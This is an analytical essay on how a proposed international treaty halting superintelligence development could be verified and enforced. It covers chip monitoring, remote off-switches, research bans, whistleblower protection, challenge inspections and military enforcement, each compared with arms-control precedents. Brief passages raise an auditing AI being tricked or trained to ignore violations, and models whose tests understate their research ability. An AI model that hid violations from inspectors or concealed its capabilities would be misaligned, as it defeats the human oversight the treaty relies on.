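The best-known timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the American think tank CNAS. The report estimated how long development would take for different kinds of adversary. According to Scher and colleagues, it gave two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret, and only months for weaker versions. Ansari cites the same report for a range of 18 months to four years, followed by another four years for chips with the new features to become widespread.

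That estimate is almost three years old, but in November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and estimated that the work would take another two to five years. The technology would then be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. They hope that adding it to existing chips would take one or two years more, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Otherwise, the world would have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones.

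Even with a finished design, Chinese inspectors would have to trust a mechanism inside an American chip, and a saboteur at the factory could change it in ways that are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The IAEA mostly avoids this problem by installing its own cameras and seals. For this reason, Cankaya would give low priority to building AI chips that both rivals trust and would put the monitoring outside the chip instead.

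### Switching chips off from a distance

The MIRI draft would also let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes doing this with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across each new chip. Each block would check for an up-to-date authorisation and stop essential functions if it found none. Ansari estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

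The same team had earlier proposed a version that uses security hardware in existing chips. It would be quicker to introduce but more vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack.

The political question of who controls the switch is harder. If the council had to agree before disabling a chip, the United States and China could each protect their own chips with a veto. If authorisations expired and both countries had to renew them, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which protects against abuse but also makes a veto more likely.

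Arms control offers little guidance on remote switches for AI chips. American nuclear weapons in Europe have coded locks, and the United States keeps the codes even for bombs that allied aircraft would carry. But those are American weapons on allied territory, whereas a remote switch for AI chips could give one country power over a rival's hospitals and banks.

Cutting the chips' electricity is less elegant but relies on much more mature technology. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a reliable last resort once all the chips are in monitored buildings, and they expect hidden chips to be a harder problem than monitored ones. That seems technically right, but a treaty that relied on cutting power would also stop the permitted uses its supporters want to preserve.

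### Watching what a model is asked to do

Someone could use an existing model to design better training methods, and even perfect detection of training would miss this danger because the chips would be running only inference.

A power sensor may detect that chips are running inference, but the chips can draw nearly the same current whether they are answering a question about a protein or one about AI research. To tell these apart, inspectors would have to look at the content of the questions, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training.

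*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to screen every prompt, answer and use of a tool, such as running a program. Companies already screen some requests, for example to find users seeking help with biological weapons. But AI research is a much broader subject, and most of its tasks are ordinary programming. Someone would have to decide which work is permitted, and the software would have to apply that decision to millions of private conversations.

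Checking inference becomes more urgent as models become more capable. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, so they concentrated on preventing new training. According to Amodo, by 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers were asking the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. A treaty starting now would have to take inference more seriously than the draft does.

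Screening would also have to cover smaller clusters, because inference needs far fewer chips than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. The MIRI draft does not go that far, because it lets anyone keep 16 H100s off its register. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A researcher could therefore run the whole model on an unregistered cluster, where the checks in Article VII would not apply.

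## Limits on research and protection for whistleblowers

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify, whatever hardware the research needs. A researcher with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the treaty without training a large model.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include restrictions to slow improvements in methods, which weaken the training cap, and to cover approaches to AI that may need so little computing power that a treaty built around chips would miss them.

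### What the draft would ban

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or sharply reduce the computing it needs
- ways to spread training over many sites or get around the caps
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

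The earlier text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, went further. It restricted any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft leaves scientists more room, but it also leaves a gap, because efficiency can triple in a year without any dramatic discovery. Twelve improvements of 10% each are enough:

1.1¹² ≈ 3.1

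Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban must cover all research that might make training more efficient, but their article doesn't include this requirement.

The November draft also adds a list of approved training techniques. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list. Inspectors would read the code to check this, without having to judge whether a new method was dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes this kind of review as especially valuable because a secret project that discovered a better method could not use it on monitored chips.

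Compiling the list would be awkward because AI companies keep many of their methods secret. To get a secret method approved, a company would have to show it to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments.

The list also would not apply to small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models from 2024. Eight H100-equivalents is half the computing power the draft lets anyone keep unregistered, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the amount a developer would have to report. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger cluster to test its best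 ideas.

### Earlier limits on research

Nuclear physicists began withholding their results before any law required it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that one unpublished American paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement but got it wrong. Their mistake and the American secrecy both helped turn them to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

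The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this restraint into law. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. This rule is the closest domestic precedent for Article VIII because it covers researchers who have never worked for the government.

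Nobody knows whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face the same constitutional challenge. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the *Progressive* case, the government could cite bombs that had already exploded, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had produced no comparable demonstration. Signing a treaty would not remove the problem, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

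Nuclear secrecy is backed by a physical barrier, since someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Secrecy about AI training methods lacks a comparable barrier, because the chips needed to use them are for sale and for rent.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies stop patent applicants from publishing or using their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of secrecy orders for cryptography alone. But officials see these inventions only because the inventors apply for patents. AI researchers can post a new method online or keep it as a trade secret without applying for one.

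Cryptography is the precedent most like AI, but it is not encouraging. Until 1996, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. Scher and colleagues cite this as an example of the government holding back private development and use of a technology. But the mathematics was already in textbooks, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Opponents of the controls printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish and teach his own encryption method, sued the government, and a district court agreed that his code was speech. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and relaxed the rules much further in 2000.

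Scientists have also limited their own research. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Laboratories largely complied, and the rules loosened over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared. Article VIII could close the most profitable part of a field for decades, whereas the biologists gave up only a few experiments for a short time, when the biotechnology industry barely existed.

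Governments can also pay scientists to work on something else. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for peaceful research. It supported tens of thousands of people, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have worked for states seeking weapons. Modest grants made a large difference because many of the scientists' institutes could barely pay salaries. AI researchers would cost more, but paying 5,000 of them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

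None of these precedents is an agreement in which rival states both gave up research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer. For years, it limited the types of centrifuge Iran could test, much as the MIRI list would limit training techniques, and it barred Iran from simulating nuclear explosions on computers. But only Iran accepted these limits, in return for sanctions relief, and the United States left the deal in 2018.

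Article VIII would have to bind both leading powers in a field that is open, commercial and widely taught. About 4.8 million people have taken one online machine learning course taught by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The case that this part of the treaty is novel is much stronger than the case that it has precedent.

### Keeping track of researchers

Each government would have an agency to stay in touch with researchers working close to the banned subjects and punish violations. The United States and China would also interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. The earlier text, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, also provided for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", but the November draft dropped that.

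How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

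The estimate in the top row relies partly on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter.

Governments could keep in touch with that many people, but they would have more trouble with someone not on the list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project exploring a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

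The Chemical Weapons Convention is a direct precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. But the MIRI draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview. This protects the researcher from foreign officials but makes it dangerous to reveal a secret state project.

In late 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. The first scientists asked for private interviews insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out to have no active programme for weapons of mass destruction, so the scientists had refused because they were afraid, not because they were hiding one.

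*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible measures. Under one of the cheapest, at least five employees from different divisions of a company would regularly sign a statement that the company was doing no banned research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts in a similar way. The signed statements might deter a law-abiding company, but they would do little against a government that had ordered everyone to lie. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening.

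Much of the effect might come from the ban itself. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms, and that some might share results through an underground network, but it still expects research to slow a lot once it is illegal. Scher informally guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the figure speculative. A MIRI analysis from December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, had already suggested that the starting rate may be much faster than many people thought.

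### When AI systems do the research

That estimate assumes that research depends on people. In a 2026 statement reproduced in Clark's newsletter, senior figures at the main Western AI laboratories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that as long as AI research needs human experts, a secret project must find both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. Once AI systems can do the work, the project needs only chips and a capable model. An AI system has no employment record to monitor, and its owner can make thousands of copies of it.

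Checks on people would then lose much of their value. A government could run a large research effort with a small, carefully chosen staff, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer people might report the project. The number of researchers, estimated at 5,000, would no longer limit how much research a secret project could do.

Governments could try to restrict the AI systems instead, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. They could allow chips to run only approved models, or keep new models from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities, so inspectors could approve a model that was better at research than its tests suggested. Copies of capable existing models would also remain in circulation.

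Inspectors could also use an AI model to read all the code at an AI company and report only suspected violations, so that foreign auditors would not see the rest. They would need to know that the company had given the model all its code, and that nobody had tricked the model or trained it to ignore violations.

### Whistleblowers and asylum

Even a project with few scientists needs people to build the data centre, supply the chips and approve the spending. Article X of the MIRI draft would protect any of them who reported a violation in good faith, along with their families and close associates.

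The draft borrows from the IAEA, which has channels for reporting violations. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from their own governments. Informants depend on whatever protection their national law provides.

Some AI laws protect people who report their employers. The EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

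These laws are useful precedents for protecting a safety engineer who reports their company for breaking the rules, but they would not help an engineer in a secret government laboratory who reported the lab to a foreign inspector and was charged with spying.

Under the MIRI draft, a government could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison a whistleblower, and secrecy contracts could not be used against them. Other members would have to offer the whistleblower and their family asylum and safe passage. In effect, each government would promise not to punish its own citizens for revealing a forbidden project to its main rival.

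Countries have often taken in experts from rival countries. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. But the United States did this by choice, to gain their knowledge or keep it from others. A treaty that required countries to accept whistleblowers would go further, and one that required them not to punish their own whistleblowers would go further still. Scher and colleagues suggest that the 1951 Refugee Convention could provide a framework but might need an amendment to cover people who report AI violations.

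The draft's wording could put whistleblowers at risk. One paragraph of Article X requires the technical body to protect their identities, but another requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre to the technical body, the Chinese government could therefore receive the report. The engineer would be safer reporting directly to the United States, which the draft also allows. The earlier text did not have this conflict because it lacked the second paragraph.

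Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty, but the Executive Council acts by consensus, so either of the two powers could also block a finding that it had done so.

The draft offers whistleblowers no rewards, partly because rewards could look like payments to citizens for betraying their countries. Rewards can work well against financial crime. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

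A promise of asylum can also encourage people to lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany, made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The United States used the story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. The MIRI draft protects only people who provide credible information in good faith, but inspectors would often have to act before they knew whether a report was true.

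### Free speech, science and surveillance

The newsletter From the New World argued that the controls in an earlier proposal for AI regulation would be indistinguishable from a crackdown on ordinary people's freedom of speech and association. The objection applies more strongly to Article VIII, which would ban teaching and publishing as well as building.

The ban could also obstruct the research that a halt is supposed to make time for. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the plan in MIRI's book, points out that research on making AI safe overlaps heavily with research on making it more capable. Studying how a model works internally may reveal both how to control it and how to build a better one. The draft allows safety evaluations to be exempted from the training caps, but Article VIII has no matching exemption for safety research.

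MIRI responds to the fear of state power by noting that governments already ban dangerous technologies. The If Anyone Builds It piece *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* calls one more banned research programme "a drop in the bucket" and observes that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their power to track researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

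The nuclear comparison will convince mainly people who expect superintelligence soon. It is also less reassuring than it sounds. Nuclear secrecy did not make the United States a dictatorship, but in 1954 officials used the security system to exclude J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The government did not annul that decision until 2022. In China, where courts offer much less protection against the state, a list of researchers to interview and monitor would be easier to abuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* itself warns that governments could use some of its measures for political repression.

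In an emergency, the director-general could also immediately widen the definition of restricted research for up to thirty days. According to Mark and Scher, a major new American regulation normally goes through two official reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them. Congress would have to let the responsible agency skip most of this process before an emergency change could take effect in American law. A legal project could then be banned within days. The draft lets researchers ask what is restricted, but it gives them no right to appeal the answer.

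## Inspection on demand and enforcement by force

Articles X to XII of the MIRI draft set out what happens when one government has reason to suspect another, such as a satellite photograph, a whistleblower's report or a gap in the chip register.

### From a suspicion to an inspection

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, if the United States suspected that a building in western China held undeclared chips, it would notify China, the director-general and the Executive Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled this step, allows ten days for an explanation.

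If the explanation does not satisfy the United States, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Once the council agrees, China must open the site within 24 hours. During those hours, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Both governments must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

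An accuser that takes both steps would wait at least six days. On the draft's assumptions about speed, 2,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in that time. The inquiry would also alert the suspect, which could use a few lorries to remove the 250 servers holding those chips before the council met. A government can skip the inquiry and go straight to the council, but China would hear of the request there too.

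The evidence would be less durable than nuclear evidence. In 2003, Iran refurbished a workshop in Tehran before letting the IAEA take samples, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Wiped chips carry no such residue, so a surprise visit could find undeclared hardware but might not establish what it had been used for.

The bigger obstacle is that the council orders an inspection only by consensus, so China could veto the inspection of its own building. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

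| | Chemical Weapons Convention: challenge inspection | IAEA: special inspection | MIRI draft: challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for one | Any member | The agency | Any member |
| What it takes to start | Nothing, unless three-quarters of the council objects | The state's agreement, though the board can call on it to comply | Agreement of every council member |
| Time before inspectors enter | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours after they land | No fixed limit | 24 hours after the council decides |

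Scher and colleagues cite the convention as their model, but they left out the rule that makes its inspections hard to block.

### An inspection that no state has requested

Even that rule has never been tested. The OPCW, which enforces the convention, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025. Nor had any member requested the convention's other emergency measure, a formal investigation of alleged use. Governments have instead asked for missions designed case by case, in Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere.

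The organisation trains for challenge inspections every year, but many of its members have not prepared to receive one. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a place where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies an inspection team could use.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of requests to politics. States do not formally accuse a violator backed by a great power. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it loses face if the inspectors find nothing. The convention does not allow the secretariat to start an investigation on its own initiative, as the OPCW's director-general reminded members in October 2025.

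States have sometimes used force in place of an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and that their choice of one target was questionable.

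States have been more willing to request clarification, the step before a challenge inspection. In November 2026, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that some members had formally made such a request to Sudan. The Washington Post had reported that Sudan had a secret stock of chlorine weapons, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

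The IAEA has demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes only once. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993, the agency demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it was leaving the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, but inspectors never got into either site.

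Scher and colleagues mention this case as a precedent for using intelligence supplied by governments. It is a good one, since the photographs and samples exposed a false declaration. But it is also a precedent for what happens when a suspected violator refuses to let inspectors in.

### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that need no accusation. Their proposed organisation would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing in the data would automatically give inspectors the right to visit.

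No arms control treaty appears to have done this, but several contain parts of it:

- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions. An inspection would still need a request from a member and 30 votes on a 51-seat council, and the treaty has never entered into force.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, software helps to choose some civilian plants for routine inspection at random. Nobody has to accuse the owner, but the choice does not depend on an anomaly.
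- The IAEA can ask for access to undeclared locations on its own initiative in states that have accepted its wider inspection powers. Officials decide when to ask.

An automatic trigger would therefore combine the test ban's sensors with the IAEA's freedom to act without an accuser. False alarms are its main technical problem, as they are for power sensors on individual chips. If the trigger were too sensitive, inspectors would use up the MIRI draft's 20 visits almost immediately, and each mistaken visit would let a rival see inside a legal site. If it were not sensitive enough, a careful cheat could avoid setting it off. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration for later work.

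A secret site with its own generators might never appear in the data. Even if an inspection is triggered, the government can still refuse to admit the inspectors, as North Korea did.

### Iran, Syria and Russia

Neither the IAEA nor the chemical weapons organisation can do much to punish a violator. They gather evidence and leave serious penalties to the UN Security Council and individual governments, as Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* Wasil examined how this had worked in three countries, and the situation in two of them has since changed.

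UN sanctions on Iran helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal. On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

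Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to any of the bombed sites. The agency cannot account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the three months before the agency's November board meeting.

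Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to resuming inspections. Iran's ambassador replied that this reversed cause and effect, because the attacks had interrupted the monitoring (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Both arguments have some merit. Iran had obstructed inspectors for years before the war, but they were still visiting its main enrichment plants until the bombing began.

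According to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, the bombing set back Iran's nuclear programme but may have strengthened the leadership's determination to get a weapon. The centre did not expect full inspections to resume until Iran and the United States agreed to end the war.

The same thing could happen after an attack on a data centre. Bombs would destroy the chips, but a trained model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits on one portable drive. Inspectors who had lost access to the country could not trace the drive.

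Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after its government repeatedly used the weapons it had promised to give up. Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Syria's position changed only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors in, and in June 2026 it added facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's old declaration. In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

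AP reported in July 2026 that the organisation had restored Syria's voting rights. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, objected that inspectors had settled only seven of their 26 questions about the declaration. The work may now stop for lack of money. In November, the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The organisation proposed in the MIRI draft would depend even more on American payments, since only council members would fund its regular budget.

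The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. In a 2026 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government accused Russia of "habitual use" of banned chemicals. OPCW experts have analysed samples at Ukraine's request, but no state has asked for a challenge inspection of Russia. Members voted Russia off the OPCW's 41-seat council. The MIRI draft has no procedure for removing the United States or China from its own council.

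The inspectors often uncovered real violations in these cases. What followed depended on who the violator was and who its friends were.

### Protective actions

If the council in MIRI's draft treaty finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", such as cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, these actions are supposed to be a last resort, after trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

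A state that acts must publish its reasons as soon as security permits, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

Any party may take protective action without the council's recommendation if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or intends to do so imminently. The council reviews the action, but only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

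Under these rules, inspecting a building requires the consent of both governments, but either can decide alone to bomb it. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could not send its own inspectors under the treaty, but it could still claim a right to attack. Adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would reduce this danger, because a suspicious government would have another option to try before using force.

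Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave such threats unspoken, as similar agreements often do. They make the threat explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone understands the threat, particularly against a government that wrongly believes a hastily built superintelligence would benefit it. Writing the rules down also lets them limit the use of force.

The precedents Scher and colleagues cite show that states have used force and sanctions against weapons programmes, but provide much less evidence that states have agreed to let one another do so. This table also includes Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, which they do not cite.

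| Action | Who took it | Legal authority | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor | Israel | Israel claimed self-defence; the Security Council unanimously condemned it | Iraq pursued a secret bomb programme |
| 1998 strikes on Iraq | United States and Britain | They relied on earlier Council resolutions; Russia and China disagreed | Inspectors stayed out for almost four years |
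| 2006 sanctions on North Korea | Security Council | Chapter VII of the UN Charter | North Korea kept testing weapons |
| Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran found in 2010 | Reportedly the United States and Israel | Neither publicly claimed any | Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges |
| June 2025 strikes on Iran | Israel and the United States | Both claimed self-defence; many states disputed it | Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites |

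Only the sanctions were clearly authorised, under the UN Charter rather than an arms control treaty. The 1998 and 2025 strikes both ended inspections that the attackers had said they wanted to enforce.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

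The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed of AI may require states to act before an attack. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explains why this argument is hard to make even for nuclear weapons. The American strikes were lawful only if Israel's were. Israel's main argument holds only if international law allows self-defence before an attack and an Iranian attack was imminent, a standard that has traditionally been strict. At the Security Council's emergency meeting, only Israel clearly supported the American action. The Arms Control Association's *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) found no imminent nuclear threat to justify the attacks of February 2026.

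A training run is further from an armed attack than a stock of enriched uranium is. Yet under the MIRI draft, someone who secretly repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can already download, would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That presumption is a poor reason for an air strike, although it means inspectors would not have to guess what a developer intends.

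States might be able to consent in advance to enforcement by force. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and at least one treaty has a clause similar to MIRI's. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take "action" alone to restore Cyprus's constitutional order if they could not agree on a joint response. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. Turkey said it did when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup. The treaty required any action to have the "sole aim" of restoring the earlier order, but Turkish troops remain in northern Cyprus more than fifty years later.

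The African Union has a safer version of enforcement by force. Its members agreed in 2000 that the union could intervene in any member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The assembly of member governments must approve any intervention, and it has never approved one.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main body of rules about treaties, creates further problems for the draft. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

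- **Consent.** Article 53 voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The UN lawyers who prepared the convention gave the Charter's ban on force as a leading example. Supporters of the draft could answer that an attack to which the target has agreed does not break the ban. That answer is much weaker if the target objects when the aircraft arrive.
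- **States outside the treaty.** Article 34 says that a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. If India stayed out, for example, the members could not give one another a legal right to bomb Indian data centres.
- **The promise not to retaliate.** Members would agree not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or to answer it with sanctions. They can probably give up sanctions in this way. But the promise covers only actions that meet the draft's conditions, and a government under attack would deny that they did. Its allies outside the treaty would have promised nothing.

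If the treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, Article 103 gives the Charter priority. The Security Council is therefore the strongest legal route, since its binding decisions apply to every UN member. Such a decision would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

A resolution adopted alongside the treaty could partly solve the veto problem. When the Council endorsed the 2015 Iran deal, it decided that sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into force the following month.

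An AI treaty could copy this procedure for sanctions, though their effect would still depend on governments enforcing them. Iran disputes that the restored resolutions are legitimate. The procedure also offers no precedent for an automatic right to use force.

Even lawful force could be dangerous. The two countries with the most AI computing power both have nuclear weapons, and no treaty clause could guarantee that either would accept a strike on its data centres. Against a weaker country, the greater risk is that force would be misused, because the attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq after judging its evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to be credible, but that evidence was wrong.

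The threat of force could also undermine the inspections. A complete register of chips would give an attacker the location of every large data centre. States accepted that risk under START I, where both sides could retaliate. A country that could not retaliate would have more reason to hide some of its chips. Iran now cites the threat of further attacks when it rejects unlimited inspections.

### Leaving the treaty

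Like the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the MIRI draft would let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The state would have to give 12 months' notice, as under the Outer Space Treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

During that year, the draft requires the departing state to remove every cluster above the 16-chip limit and all its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no withdrawal clause that goes this far.

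Libya set a partial precedent in 2004 when it let the United States fly out its nuclear equipment, but Libya was giving up a secret programme to improve relations with the West. A state leaving a treaty to build superintelligence has the opposite aim. To comply, the United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry before it could leave the treaty.

North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows how little a notice period can matter. It had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Arms Control Today's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* describes that exit as illegal and without proper notice. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that did not stop it from building more.

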